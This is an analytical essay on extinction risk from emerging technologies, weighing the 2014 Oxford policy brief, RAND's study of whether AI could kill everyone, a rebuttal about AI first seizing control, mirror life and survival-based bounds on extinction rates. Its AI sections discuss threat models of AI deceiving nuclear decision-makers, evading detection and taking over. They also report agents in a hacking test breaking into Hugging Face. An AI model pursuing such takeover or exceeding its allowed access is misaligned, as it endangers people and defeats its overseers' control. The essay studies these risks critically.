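# Extinction-scale technological risk as a reason to prioritise the governance of emerging technologies

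## What the argument claims and where it came from

Extinction-scale technological risk is the possibility that a technology kills every human. Since the 1950s, a number of scientists and philosophers have argued that this possibility is real and that governments should therefore make controlling certain technologies a high priority. Early versions of the argument concerned nuclear weapons. Later ones concern emerging technologies, which people are still developing or spreading and whose full effects nobody has observed. The usual examples are engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence (AI) and geoengineering (deliberately altering the Earth's climate). In this debate, "governance" includes technical standards, funding rules, oversight bodies and professional norms as well as laws and treaties.

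### Two statements from 2014

The two clearest versions written for policymakers date from the autumn of 2014. The first, *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), is a twelve-page brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, Nick Bostrom, Niel Bowerman, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Toby Ord, all then at Oxford or Cambridge, wrote the brief, which covers four technologies. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, could allow a small group to build a pathogen that combines high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period. With geoengineering, a single country could try to cool the planet by pumping sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere, and cause drought or ozone loss in the process. Distributed manufacturing, of which 3D printing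 is an early form, could put weapons production beyond the reach of government controls. The brief describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that aims to think and plan across all the domains humans can. AGI might give its controllers a decisive advantage over everyone else, or take destructive actions that nobody foresaw while carrying out a task.

The Future of Humanity Institute's brief treats these risks as one class of problem. The losses could run to hundreds of millions or billions of deaths, and in some cases to the whole species. The technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which need rare uranium or plutonium. Development may also be sudden, as it was with nuclear weapons, when only six years separated Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt from the bombing of Hiroshima. There are no historical frequencies from which to calculate a probability,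 and nobody can learn to manage such a risk by trial and error. The brief puts the value of insuring against technological catastrophe at $200 billion a year or more, and attributes the lack of effort so far to market failure and short election cycles. Its proposals are mild by comparison, and include an independent review, entries in national risk registers, screening of orders by companies that synthesise DNA, compulsory insurance for dangerous research, and safe virtual environments for testing AI.

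The second document is a chapter by Beckstead and Ord (2014), *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. It appeared that November in *Innovation* (Government Office for Science, 2014), the evidence volume for the first annual report of Mark Walport, the UK Government's Chief Scientific Adviser. In his foreword, Walport describes the chapters as their authors' personal views, so the chapter is not a statement of government policy. It also does not independently confirm the brief, because Beckstead and Ord signed both and the chapter's first reference is to the brief.

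The one substantive difference between the brief and the chapter is in which technologies they link to existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The brief names only synthetic biology and AGI as threats to human survival. The chapter leaves out distributed manufacturing, and its conclusion lists geoengineering as a possible source of existential risk, along with pathogens and AI. The chapter's case study on geoengineering, by Huw Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, also treats it as a potential source of existential risk. However, the harm they describe is a "global catastrophe" from unexpected effects on the climate or marine life, and they don't explain how this could lead to extinction.

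Beckstead and Ord begin by conceding that new technologies have generally been good for people. Over the past 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in real terms, and life expectancy doubled from about 40 years to 80. Technology produced much of this gain, and the figures already reflect the harm from industrial accidents and unintended side effects.

The record of past technologies consists of harms to workers, consumers, local communities and the environment, which societies survived and could respond to with new rules. Humanity could not recover from extinction, so a favourable average over past technologies could never include a case of it. Beckstead and Ord also give positive reasons to expect exceptions to that average. The atomic bomb was the first technology that could have destroyed most or all of the world's population, and President Kennedy later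 put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Natural selection limits how dangerous pathogens become, because one that is too deadly and too contagious eliminates its hosts, but someone designing a pathogen could remove that limit.

This reasoning is sound, but it mostly shows that the good record is weak evidence of safety. The probability of disaster could still be high or tiny. Beckstead and Ord acknowledge that in 2014 ordinary pandemics were a greater threat than the engineered ones they describe.

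### The premises

Neither document numbers its steps. Written out, the argument needs six premises:

1. A technology could cause human extinction.
2. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
3. The danger may arrive before institutions are ready for it.
4. The loss would be immense.
5. Governance can lower the risk.
6. The effort is worth more than its alternatives.

From these it follows that governing the technology should rank high among public priorities.

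The first, second, third and fifth premises are empirical. Laboratory results, forecasts and the history of regulation all bear on them, even where the evidence is thin. The fourth is moral. How many people would die and how many might otherwise have been born are factual questions, but no fact settles how bad it would be for those future people never to exist. The sixth is both empirical and moral, because a comparison with other uses of the same money requires estimating the results and deciding how to value them.

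The moral premise is easy to overlook because almost everyone accepts some form of it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes antinatalism, which denies the premise and holds that humanity's extinction is better than its long survival, even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off. An antinatalist could agree with every forecast in the 2014 documents and still reject their conclusion.

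Some disputes about AI risk are over definitions rather than facts or values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public figures' arguments about AI risk into separate premises and labels each one factual, evaluative or definitional. One case is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who regards claims that AI will destroy humanity as unfounded speculation. One of his premises is definitional: claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are unfalsifiable religious speculation rather than science. A new probability estimate would not answer this premise, because he disputes whether such estimates are scientific at all. A useful reply would have to address what counts as evidence for an event that has never happened.

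The argument fails if any one premise fails. If no technology could cause extinction, governments may still face a terrible disaster, but not one with the special stakes of extinction. If the probability is negligible, the technology is one of many things that could conceivably kill everyone but almost certainly will not. If institutions will be ready in time, they can wait and regulate the technology as it appears, as societies did with railways and roads. If the loss is not immense, there is no reason to give it unusual weight. If governance cannot lower the risk, spending on it achieves nothing, however great the danger. And if the same effort would do more good elsewhere, it should go there. A person may still support one of the proposed policies for another reason. Screening DNA orders, for example, would be sensible against a terrorist who could kill only thousands.

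The argument needs all six premises, so confidence in it should be lower than confidence in any one of them. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set about a 26% chance of being true (0.8⁶). But the premises are not independent. The second and fourth are especially closely tied, because the usual measure of a risk is its expected cost, the probability multiplied by the loss. Beckstead and Ord use this measure when they write that "even an extremely small risk can carry an unacceptably large expected cost". The greater the loss, the smaller the probability that still counts as more than negligible, so a reader who accepts that the loss would be vast has already accepted much of the second premise. Whether governments should use expected cost to judge risks with very small probabilities is one of the main points in dispute.

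The sixth premise gets the least support in 2014. Neither document compares the benefits of its proposals with their cost, or with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, such as against malaria.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

The first premise is about extinction, the death of every human being. Writers often use two broader terms in its place. A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. There is no agreed threshold, but the Future of Humanity Institute's brief refers to hundreds of millions or billions of deaths. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a preprint on AI, distinguishes three endpoints that writers tend to conflate: literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation, and the permanent disempowerment of human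 beings, in which billions of people might still be alive.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so a consistent forecaster's probability of it must be at least as high as their probability of extinction, and may be much higher. Quoting the probability of existential catastrophe as though it were the probability of extinction overstates the risk of extinction. The wider term also requires a moral judgement, because one has to decide what a good future would be before saying that humanity has lost it.

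Showing that a technology could cause extinction takes more evidence than showing that it could cause a global catastrophe. One example is nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. Ehrlich et al. (1983) wrote in *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* that the human population could conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that extinction "cannot be excluded". The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a cold so long that most people would starve, but calls it debatable whether the species would end. If the climate models are right and 99% of eight billion people die, 80 million would remain, and even a 99.99% death rate would leave 800,000.

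Evidence about temperature and crop yields supports the claim that billions would starve. The claim that humanity would go extinct also needs a reason why no group of survivors anywhere could feed itself and raise children. Saying that extinction "cannot be excluded" means that there is no evidence either way on whether any group could do so.

### From the hydrogen bomb to existential risk

Novelists imagined human extinction well before scientists took it up. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) cite Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague and other disasters leave one survivor, and Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about self-improving machines ending humanity. Scientists first worried about extinction while building the atomic bomb, when some wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Their colleagues soon dismissed that idea, but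 other fears lasted longer. Veterans of the bomb project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock has shown since 1947 how close its editors think the world is to destroying itself.

On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a radio talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls his most celebrated BBC broadcast. It led to *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), a joint statement the following July with nine other scientists. The manifesto already distinguished disaster from extinction. The signatories wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries if a war exterminated everybody in London, New York and Moscow, but they feared that radioactive dust from hydrogen bombs might spread far beyond the targets and kill everyone, most of them slowly. They claimed only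 that this was possible, and that the experts who knew most were the gloomiest.

Russell and Einstein had less faith in the governance of a technology than their successors do. They expected both sides to break any ban on hydrogen bombs as soon as war began, so they saw a ban as a first step and asked governments to give up war. The manifesto led to something more modest and perhaps more useful, the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. Beard and Bronson credit these meetings with vital preparatory work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention.

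In the 1980s the emphasis moved from the people a war would kill to the people who would never live. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) estimated that about 500 trillion people were yet to come if humanity lasts ten million years, and concluded that extinction was a million times worse than a war that kills "only" hundreds of millions. He noted that some policymakers had dismissed talk of extinction as alarmist or irrelevant. A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the last two is greater than the difference between the first two, though he believed most people would disagree (the EA Forum's *Derek Parfit* sets out the comparison).

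Most earlier writers had considered one threat at a time. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), SJ Beard and Emile Torres write that the study of existential risk became a single field with a paper Bostrom published in 2002. He defined the risk by its outcome, whatever the cause, and included futures in which humanity survives but never realises its potential. Beard and Torres trace his approach to two moral views. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that adds most to total well-being, including the well-being of additional people. Transhumanism holds that humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom calculated that, on many theories of value, even a small cut in the risk has "enormous expected value".

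Two books brought the subject to a wider public. In *Our Final Century* (2003), the cosmologist Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the next hundred years. Beard and Torres consider this number to have little scientific value, and it concerns the survival of civilisation, not of the species. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner treated extinction as a problem for cost-benefit analysis and put its cost, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, a figure that the political theorist Rendall cites alongside Parfit's comparison. Posner also wrote the scenario that the 2014 brief quotes at length, in which terrorists release an incurable smallpox strain in major airports. It kills everyone except a few people in remote places, who soon die too because they lack the skills and facilities to control the disease, though Posner does not explain how the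 virus reaches them.

The 2014 documents draw on all of this, but they offer a broader range of reasons than Bostrom does. The brief considers deaths among people now alive, lost economic output and the interests of "our children and grandchildren" before the trillions of people who might live later, and it does not draw on transhumanism. Rejecting the moral views behind the 2002 paper therefore does not refute the argument, though the fourth premise is weaker if the distant future is left out.

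The official response was unenthusiastic. In the main report, *Innovation*, Walport and Craig (2014) warned against the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may set off unforeseen consequences and so threaten the human race. They described Beckstead and Ord's subject as a very narrow class of risk about which there is little evidence, and recommended constant horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of new problems. They generally advised judging particular uses of a technology, so that an assessment of a genetically modified organism would consider which gene was involved, in what organism, and for what purpose. Beckstead and Ord, by contrast, had recommended that governments address unprecedented risks as a class, because analysts can assess them in similar ways and the prudent responses are often similar. In *Existential Risk*, Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues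 (2017) kept to that approach and called on the international community to build the capacity to deal with existential risk as such.

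## Showing how a technology could kill everyone

To support the first premise, an author has to describe how a starting event, such as a laboratory leak or a missile launch, could lead to the death of every human being. Published accounts tend to describe the early stages in detail but give little detail about how the last people would die.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), split the path to extinction into three stages, each with a layer of defence that normally stops a disaster. A disaster causes extinction only if it gets past all three. The first layer is prevention, as people avoid and discourage activities that hurt them. If a catastrophe happens anyway, a response may contain it before it becomes global. The last layer is resilience. People live all over the planet, some cut off from outsiders for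 months at a time and some with several years of stored food, and a small number of survivors might rebuild.

They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe kills everyone. If each were 10%, for illustration, p would be 0.1%. The formula is just the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so there is little to dispute. It is useful because an author who uses it has to argue for e separately. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula more familiar in national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. That works well for most disasters, but it includes extinction only as a very large consequence, so an analyst can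 apply it without asking how the survivors would die.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors also classify risks by how they get through each layer. The table gives four of their cases, with their labels explained.

| Case | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malicious: a small group intends the harm | Cascading: it grows in many steps | Vector: it travels with the people it infects |
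| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident: people foresaw the danger but did not want it | Leverage: a few people can set off a whole arsenal | Habitat: survivors cannot grow food |
| A proxy war turns nuclear and civilisation never recovers | Conflict: many people do harm deliberately | Leverage | Capability: humanity can no longer survive a later disaster |
| An AI learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen: nobody foresaw the harm | Leverage: one technical advance brings great power | Agency: something deliberately tries to reach everyone |

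With the engineered virus, prevention fails if a group wants to release it, is able to, and isn't stopped in time. The outbreak then grows from one infection to the next, which gives governments many chances to intervene, though early action is far more effective than late action. The response fails if the disease spreads unrecognised during a long incubation period, or if distrust between countries prevents a joint effort. By then the outbreak may be a global catastrophe.

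The last stage is harder. The virus spreads from person to person, so it doesn't reach people who never meet a carrier. To kill everyone, it would have to reach disaster shelters, submarine crews and isolated peoples, and Posner's smallpox scenario doesn't show how it would.

The two nuclear cases show that one technology could lead to extinction in quite different ways, which need different evidence. Climate models and crop yields are relevant to the false alarm case. The proxy war case depends on whether a collapsed civilisation would stay collapsed, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an open question.

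### From billions of deaths to all

Many claims about extinction leave out the last stage. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article from September 2026, write that a single gallon of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". That condition assumes all of g and e. A count of lethal doses gives no reason to think that every person on Earth could receive one. The article credits deterrence for why this has never happened, but another explanation is that no such distribution is possible.

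A more careful source has a similar gap. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* assessed 17 threats and gave two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, "extinction potential" this century, though it described the likelihood of both as low. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, and warned that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region of the world. The accidents and close calls are evidence about c. The famine is evidence about g, but a famine in every region could still leave survivors in every region. A more cautious review of the possible causes, *Extinction of the human species*, finds that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are worth preventing because they could be catastrophic,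 but that it is unclear whether they could plausibly cause extinction.

*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different parts of the world would withstand seven kinds of disaster, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks and pandemics. No place is resilient against all seven, though Australia does well against the widest range. This does not mean that any one of the disasters would kill everyone, because humanity could survive each one in a different refuge. The finding matters more for two disasters in quick succession, which Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think could cause extinction even if neither would alone.

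### RAND's search for a path

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team doubted that forecasts of AI extinction were much use to policymakers, so they instead tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They then examined three means an AI might use.

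**Nuclear weapons.** Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Humans are too numerous and too spread out to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The RAND team also considered how an AI might bring about a launch. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, a government might give AI a role in nuclear decisions, or an AI might deceive the people who make them or gain unauthorised control. The team "could find no plausible way" for any of this to end in extinction.

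On c, the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's conclusion that safeguards in command systems prevent AI from causing nuclear use "at present", and that this could change. The separate finding on e depends on the size of today's arsenals, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a much larger industrial base could build much larger stockpiles. The asteroid comparison is also weaker than it looks, because it does not establish how much ash would be enough to kill everyone.

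**Pathogens.** Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually restore the species, so a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would fall well short of RAND's threshold for extinction. The team judged that near-total lethality was probably attainable, and that an AI could spread disease quickly around the world. The main obstacle was again the communities that would isolate themselves. An AI would have to find and kill them after the people who ran its power stations and data centres had died. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

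**Geoengineering.** RAND thinks ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

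This is the only one of RAND's scenarios in which the last deaths would follow from physics. If the whole planet were too hot to live on, nobody would have to hunt for survivors. The plan is more likely to fail much earlier, because someone would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose from inspectors, scientists and the workforce until it was too late to stop the warming.

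In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer concludes that an AI lacking any of them would fail, that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

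The study is valuable mainly because it takes extinction seriously. Its sceptical conclusion has less support, because the probability of extinction could be fairly high even if no conclusive threat has been found. The study also acknowledges that an attacker might combine methods, which might succeed together even if each would fail alone. For example, a disease would not need to be so lethal if nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres followed, and a later natural disaster could kill the few people left.

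The requirement of an objective can also be disputed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how a superintelligent AI could cause extinction using bioweapons and drones, and holds that the AI need not intend a catastrophe as long as it is competent enough to carry out plans that produce one. This could well explain billions of deaths, but it is less convincing for the last few thousand people. An AI that kills to prevent interference has little reason to pursue a fishing community on a remote island, so its plan would have to give it another reason.

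### If an AI already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that publicises such dangers, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. Its main argument was that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. People who seize power seldom begin by killing all their subjects. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had gained control in this way, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A comment defending the reply explains that the AI would have no need to hurry, because it would have billions of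 years.

The argument does remove several of RAND's obstacles, because an AI in secure control would not need to hide. It could keep human maintainers at work until it had machines to replace them, and it could take its time looking for isolated communities. If it also wanted everyone dead, e would be close to 1.

But the argument moves much of the difficulty to an earlier stage. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army whose state could staff an occupation. An AI would have to obtain something equivalent, and the Observatory can only suggest ways to do so, such as manipulating the media or stealing money and hiring people. Rotterdam is also poor evidence that an AI would face no deadline, because the occupation that followed ended after five years. An AI might hold power longer than any human regime, but that needs a separate argument.

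Secure control also weakens the AI's motive to kill. In the case Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe, the AI kills people to stop them interfering, but people who cannot resist are no longer a threat. The AI might still be indifferent to them. Broad and Metz mention the possibility that AI hoards the world's economic resources and deprives people of food, housing and medicine. This could happen without the AI wanting to kill anyone, and with unlimited time the deprivation might reach everyone, including people who grow their own food.

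The reply is stronger as an argument about existential catastrophe, because permanent loss of control could count as one even if billions of people survived. Control could also be lost without force. Benjamin Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there might be no clear moment when people lose it. To show that extinction is a risk, however, the Observatory still has to explain why the AI would use its control to kill everyone. It concedes that its account is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

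### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the evidence from real AI systems concerns the early steps on the path to extinction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

The incident is relevant to c, specifically to whether developers can contain their systems, because a test of hacking skills reached a real company when it should not have. It is also some evidence about gaining access to other people's systems, which is on RAND's list of requirements, although the systems in this case were computers and not power stations or factories.

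Breaking into a company during a hacking test is very far from aiming to cause extinction. The attack also gives no reason to think that AI systems could run without human maintainers, turn a break-in into a global catastrophe or reach isolated survivors. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, and lists what they would have to do much better, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. July's events are most relevant to evading oversight. Broad and Metz, writing two months after the attack, still thought that companies could simply shut rogue systems off.

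### Mirror life

RAND found that nothing it examined would plausibly cause extinction unless someone was trying to cause it. Mirror life may be an exception. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

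*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Adamala had worked towards building a mirror cell. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so a mirror bacterium might get past many of the defences of humans, other animals and plants. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also have little effect on it, so it could spread through the environment like an invasive species. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away.

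On Cotton-Barratt's template, the origin could be an accident or an attack, and the spread would be cascading. The last stage is unusual because an organism that lived in soil and water would not depend on people to carry it, so isolation would give less protection than it does against a virus. If it also destroyed crops, people in shelters would eventually run out of food. The *Science* paper does not predict extinction, however. Its worst case is lethal infection across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and it claims only that this could not be ruled out. That leaves open how many people would die and whether any could protect themselves and their food.

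One biological objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Some nutrients have no handedness, however, and might be enough. Another objection is that immune defences might partly work, which could be enough to leave survivors. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism is a long way off and that fear of one should not hold back useful research on the molecules.

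By then the argument was more about which earlier research to restrict than about whether anyone should build a mirror organism. The biological uncertainty is hard to reduce because there is no mirror bacterium to study, and making one would create the danger. Experts have not agreed that mirror life is an extinction threat. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites the scientists' longer technical report in its survey of highly destructive technologies, but mirror life is not one of the two threats that the Lancet Commission judged to have extinction potential in 2026.

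### Vivid stories and unknown inventions

A specific path to extinction is easier to check than a general warning, but its detail can make it seem more likely than it is. Each added step makes the story easier to picture but lowers the probability that all of it will happen. If a story has five steps, and each is 70% likely once the previous one has occurred, the whole story has about a 17% chance. Extinction through superintelligence, bioweapons and drones must therefore be less likely than extinction caused by AI in any way at all.

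For the same reason, a critic who refutes one scenario has not refuted the others. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by the Los Angeles Times, dismisses the AI scenarios as science fiction. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its approach to safety, admits in the same article that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". A reader could agree with both and still not know the overall probability of extinction across all routes.

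Bostrom avoids specific paths in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck more than careful policy for humanity not having drawn one yet, and notes that inventions can't be undone. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. Physics happened to make this difficult, but the people who first studied nuclear fission could not have known that. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, the world will eventually acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states.

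This argument can cover risks that nobody can describe in advance, and it would be unreasonable to demand a detailed path to extinction for an invention that doesn't yet exist. But the urn is a metaphor and provides no evidence that it contains a black ball. A long run of harmless draws is some evidence that black balls are rare, although, as with Beckstead and Ord's favourable average, it cannot show that there are none. The hypothesis also gives no date by which a black ball would be drawn.

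Bostrom's hypothesis also covers disasters well short of extinction. He sets the threshold for devastation at a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Someone who accepts his whole argument has accepted a claim about global catastrophe, but e is still missing. The argument supports general precautions, such as the horizon scanning that Walport and Craig recommended, more directly than it supports controls on any particular technology. A government that wants to restrict research on mirror organisms, or access to a new AI model, still needs a reason to think that particular technology is dangerous.

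## Estimating the probability from history and physical limits

Researchers have no past human extinctions to count, so they test the second premise, that the probability is not negligible, by looking at how long humanity has survived, how often smaller disasters and near misses occur, and what is physically possible. This evidence is fairly good for natural disasters and much weaker for new technologies.

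### What survival shows

The natural extinction rate is the chance per century that a natural event, such as an asteroid impact, ends humanity. Beckstead and Ord put an upper limit on it by asking how likely humanity would have been to last this long at a given rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. *Homo erectus*, a close relative, survived for about 1.8 million years, or 18,000 centuries. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, the chance of lasting that long would be (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7%. Beckstead and Ord give both results as less than 2%, which is wrong for the second, but the error barely changes the limit, because a rate of 1 in 4,600 would bring the chance down to 2%.

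The 1.8% is the chance of surviving if the rate were 1 in 500, not the chance that the rate is 1 in 500, which also depends on how plausible that rate was to begin with. The result also gives only an upper limit on the rate, because a rate of one in a million would fit the record just as well.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, developed the same reasoning. If μ is the annual extinction rate, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They calculated limits for different records and different levels of confidence:

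| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the limit | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | One in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 10% | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 10% | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

The first limit is looser than Beckstead and Ord's because it is set to hold with near certainty. The tightest limit depends on the further assumption that modern humans have the same extinction rate as all earlier members of the genus Homo.

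Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance per year for any one species. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years. If each one killed everyone, the yearly risk of extinction would exceed the limit of 1 in 87,000, but people in South Africa appear to have thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years.

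### Only survivors can do the calculation

Anyone who examines humanity's record will find that humanity has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that the long history of life on Earth therefore can't rule out even the hypothesis that an average region of the cosmos is sterilised every 10,000 years. Earth might just have been extremely lucky.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this observer selection problem with a toy model of a supervolcano. Suppose, for example, that an eruption has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption and five have an eruption that humanity survives. Geologists would find traces of an eruption in only five of the 55 inhabited worlds, or 9%, although the true chance was 50%.

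Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that being alive is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. If the example is extended to ten periods, the chance of surviving them all is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, when the chance of an eruption in each is 50%, and 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, when it is 10%. A survivor should therefore shift strongly towards the 10% figure. Thomas argues that this effect cancels the gap in the geological record, so the observed frequency of eruptions is a reliable guide to their probability, much as the observed frequency of heads is for someone tossing a coin of unknown bias.

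Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a middle position. They model the time a species needs to become capable of studying its own past. If the probability of this happening is the same every year, observer selection raises their upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. If species usually die out quickly, the few that produce scientists do so unusually early, so their scientists look back on a short history. A history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate.

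The defence fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If it took exactly 195,000 years, every species able to ask the question would have survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think a fixed time is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. Thomas's reply is convincing in the toy case, but the natural limit does not depend on it, because a correction by a factor of less than two would still leave natural extinction very unlikely in any one century.

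Tegmark and Bostrom also found a way to avoid the problem. If planets were often sterilised, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They conclude from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such events strike a habitable planet less than about once in a billion years. The result covers only disasters that permanently sterilise a planet, and Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear war and engineered microorganisms.

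### The short record of new technologies

All these limits assume that the risk is no greater today than it was for humanity's ancestors, which is not quite true even for natural hazards. A government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local. *Extinction of the human species* cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the natural limit leaves out the fragility of modern civilisation. The limit still provides a check. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, anyone who thinks a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870.

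The record for nuclear weapons begins in 1945. Under the formula e^(−μt), humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving those 81 years if the annual extinction rate were about 2.8%, which amounts to a 94% chance of extinction per century. At that level of confidence, survival rules out only risks above this very high level. There is no such record for a technology that nobody has built yet.

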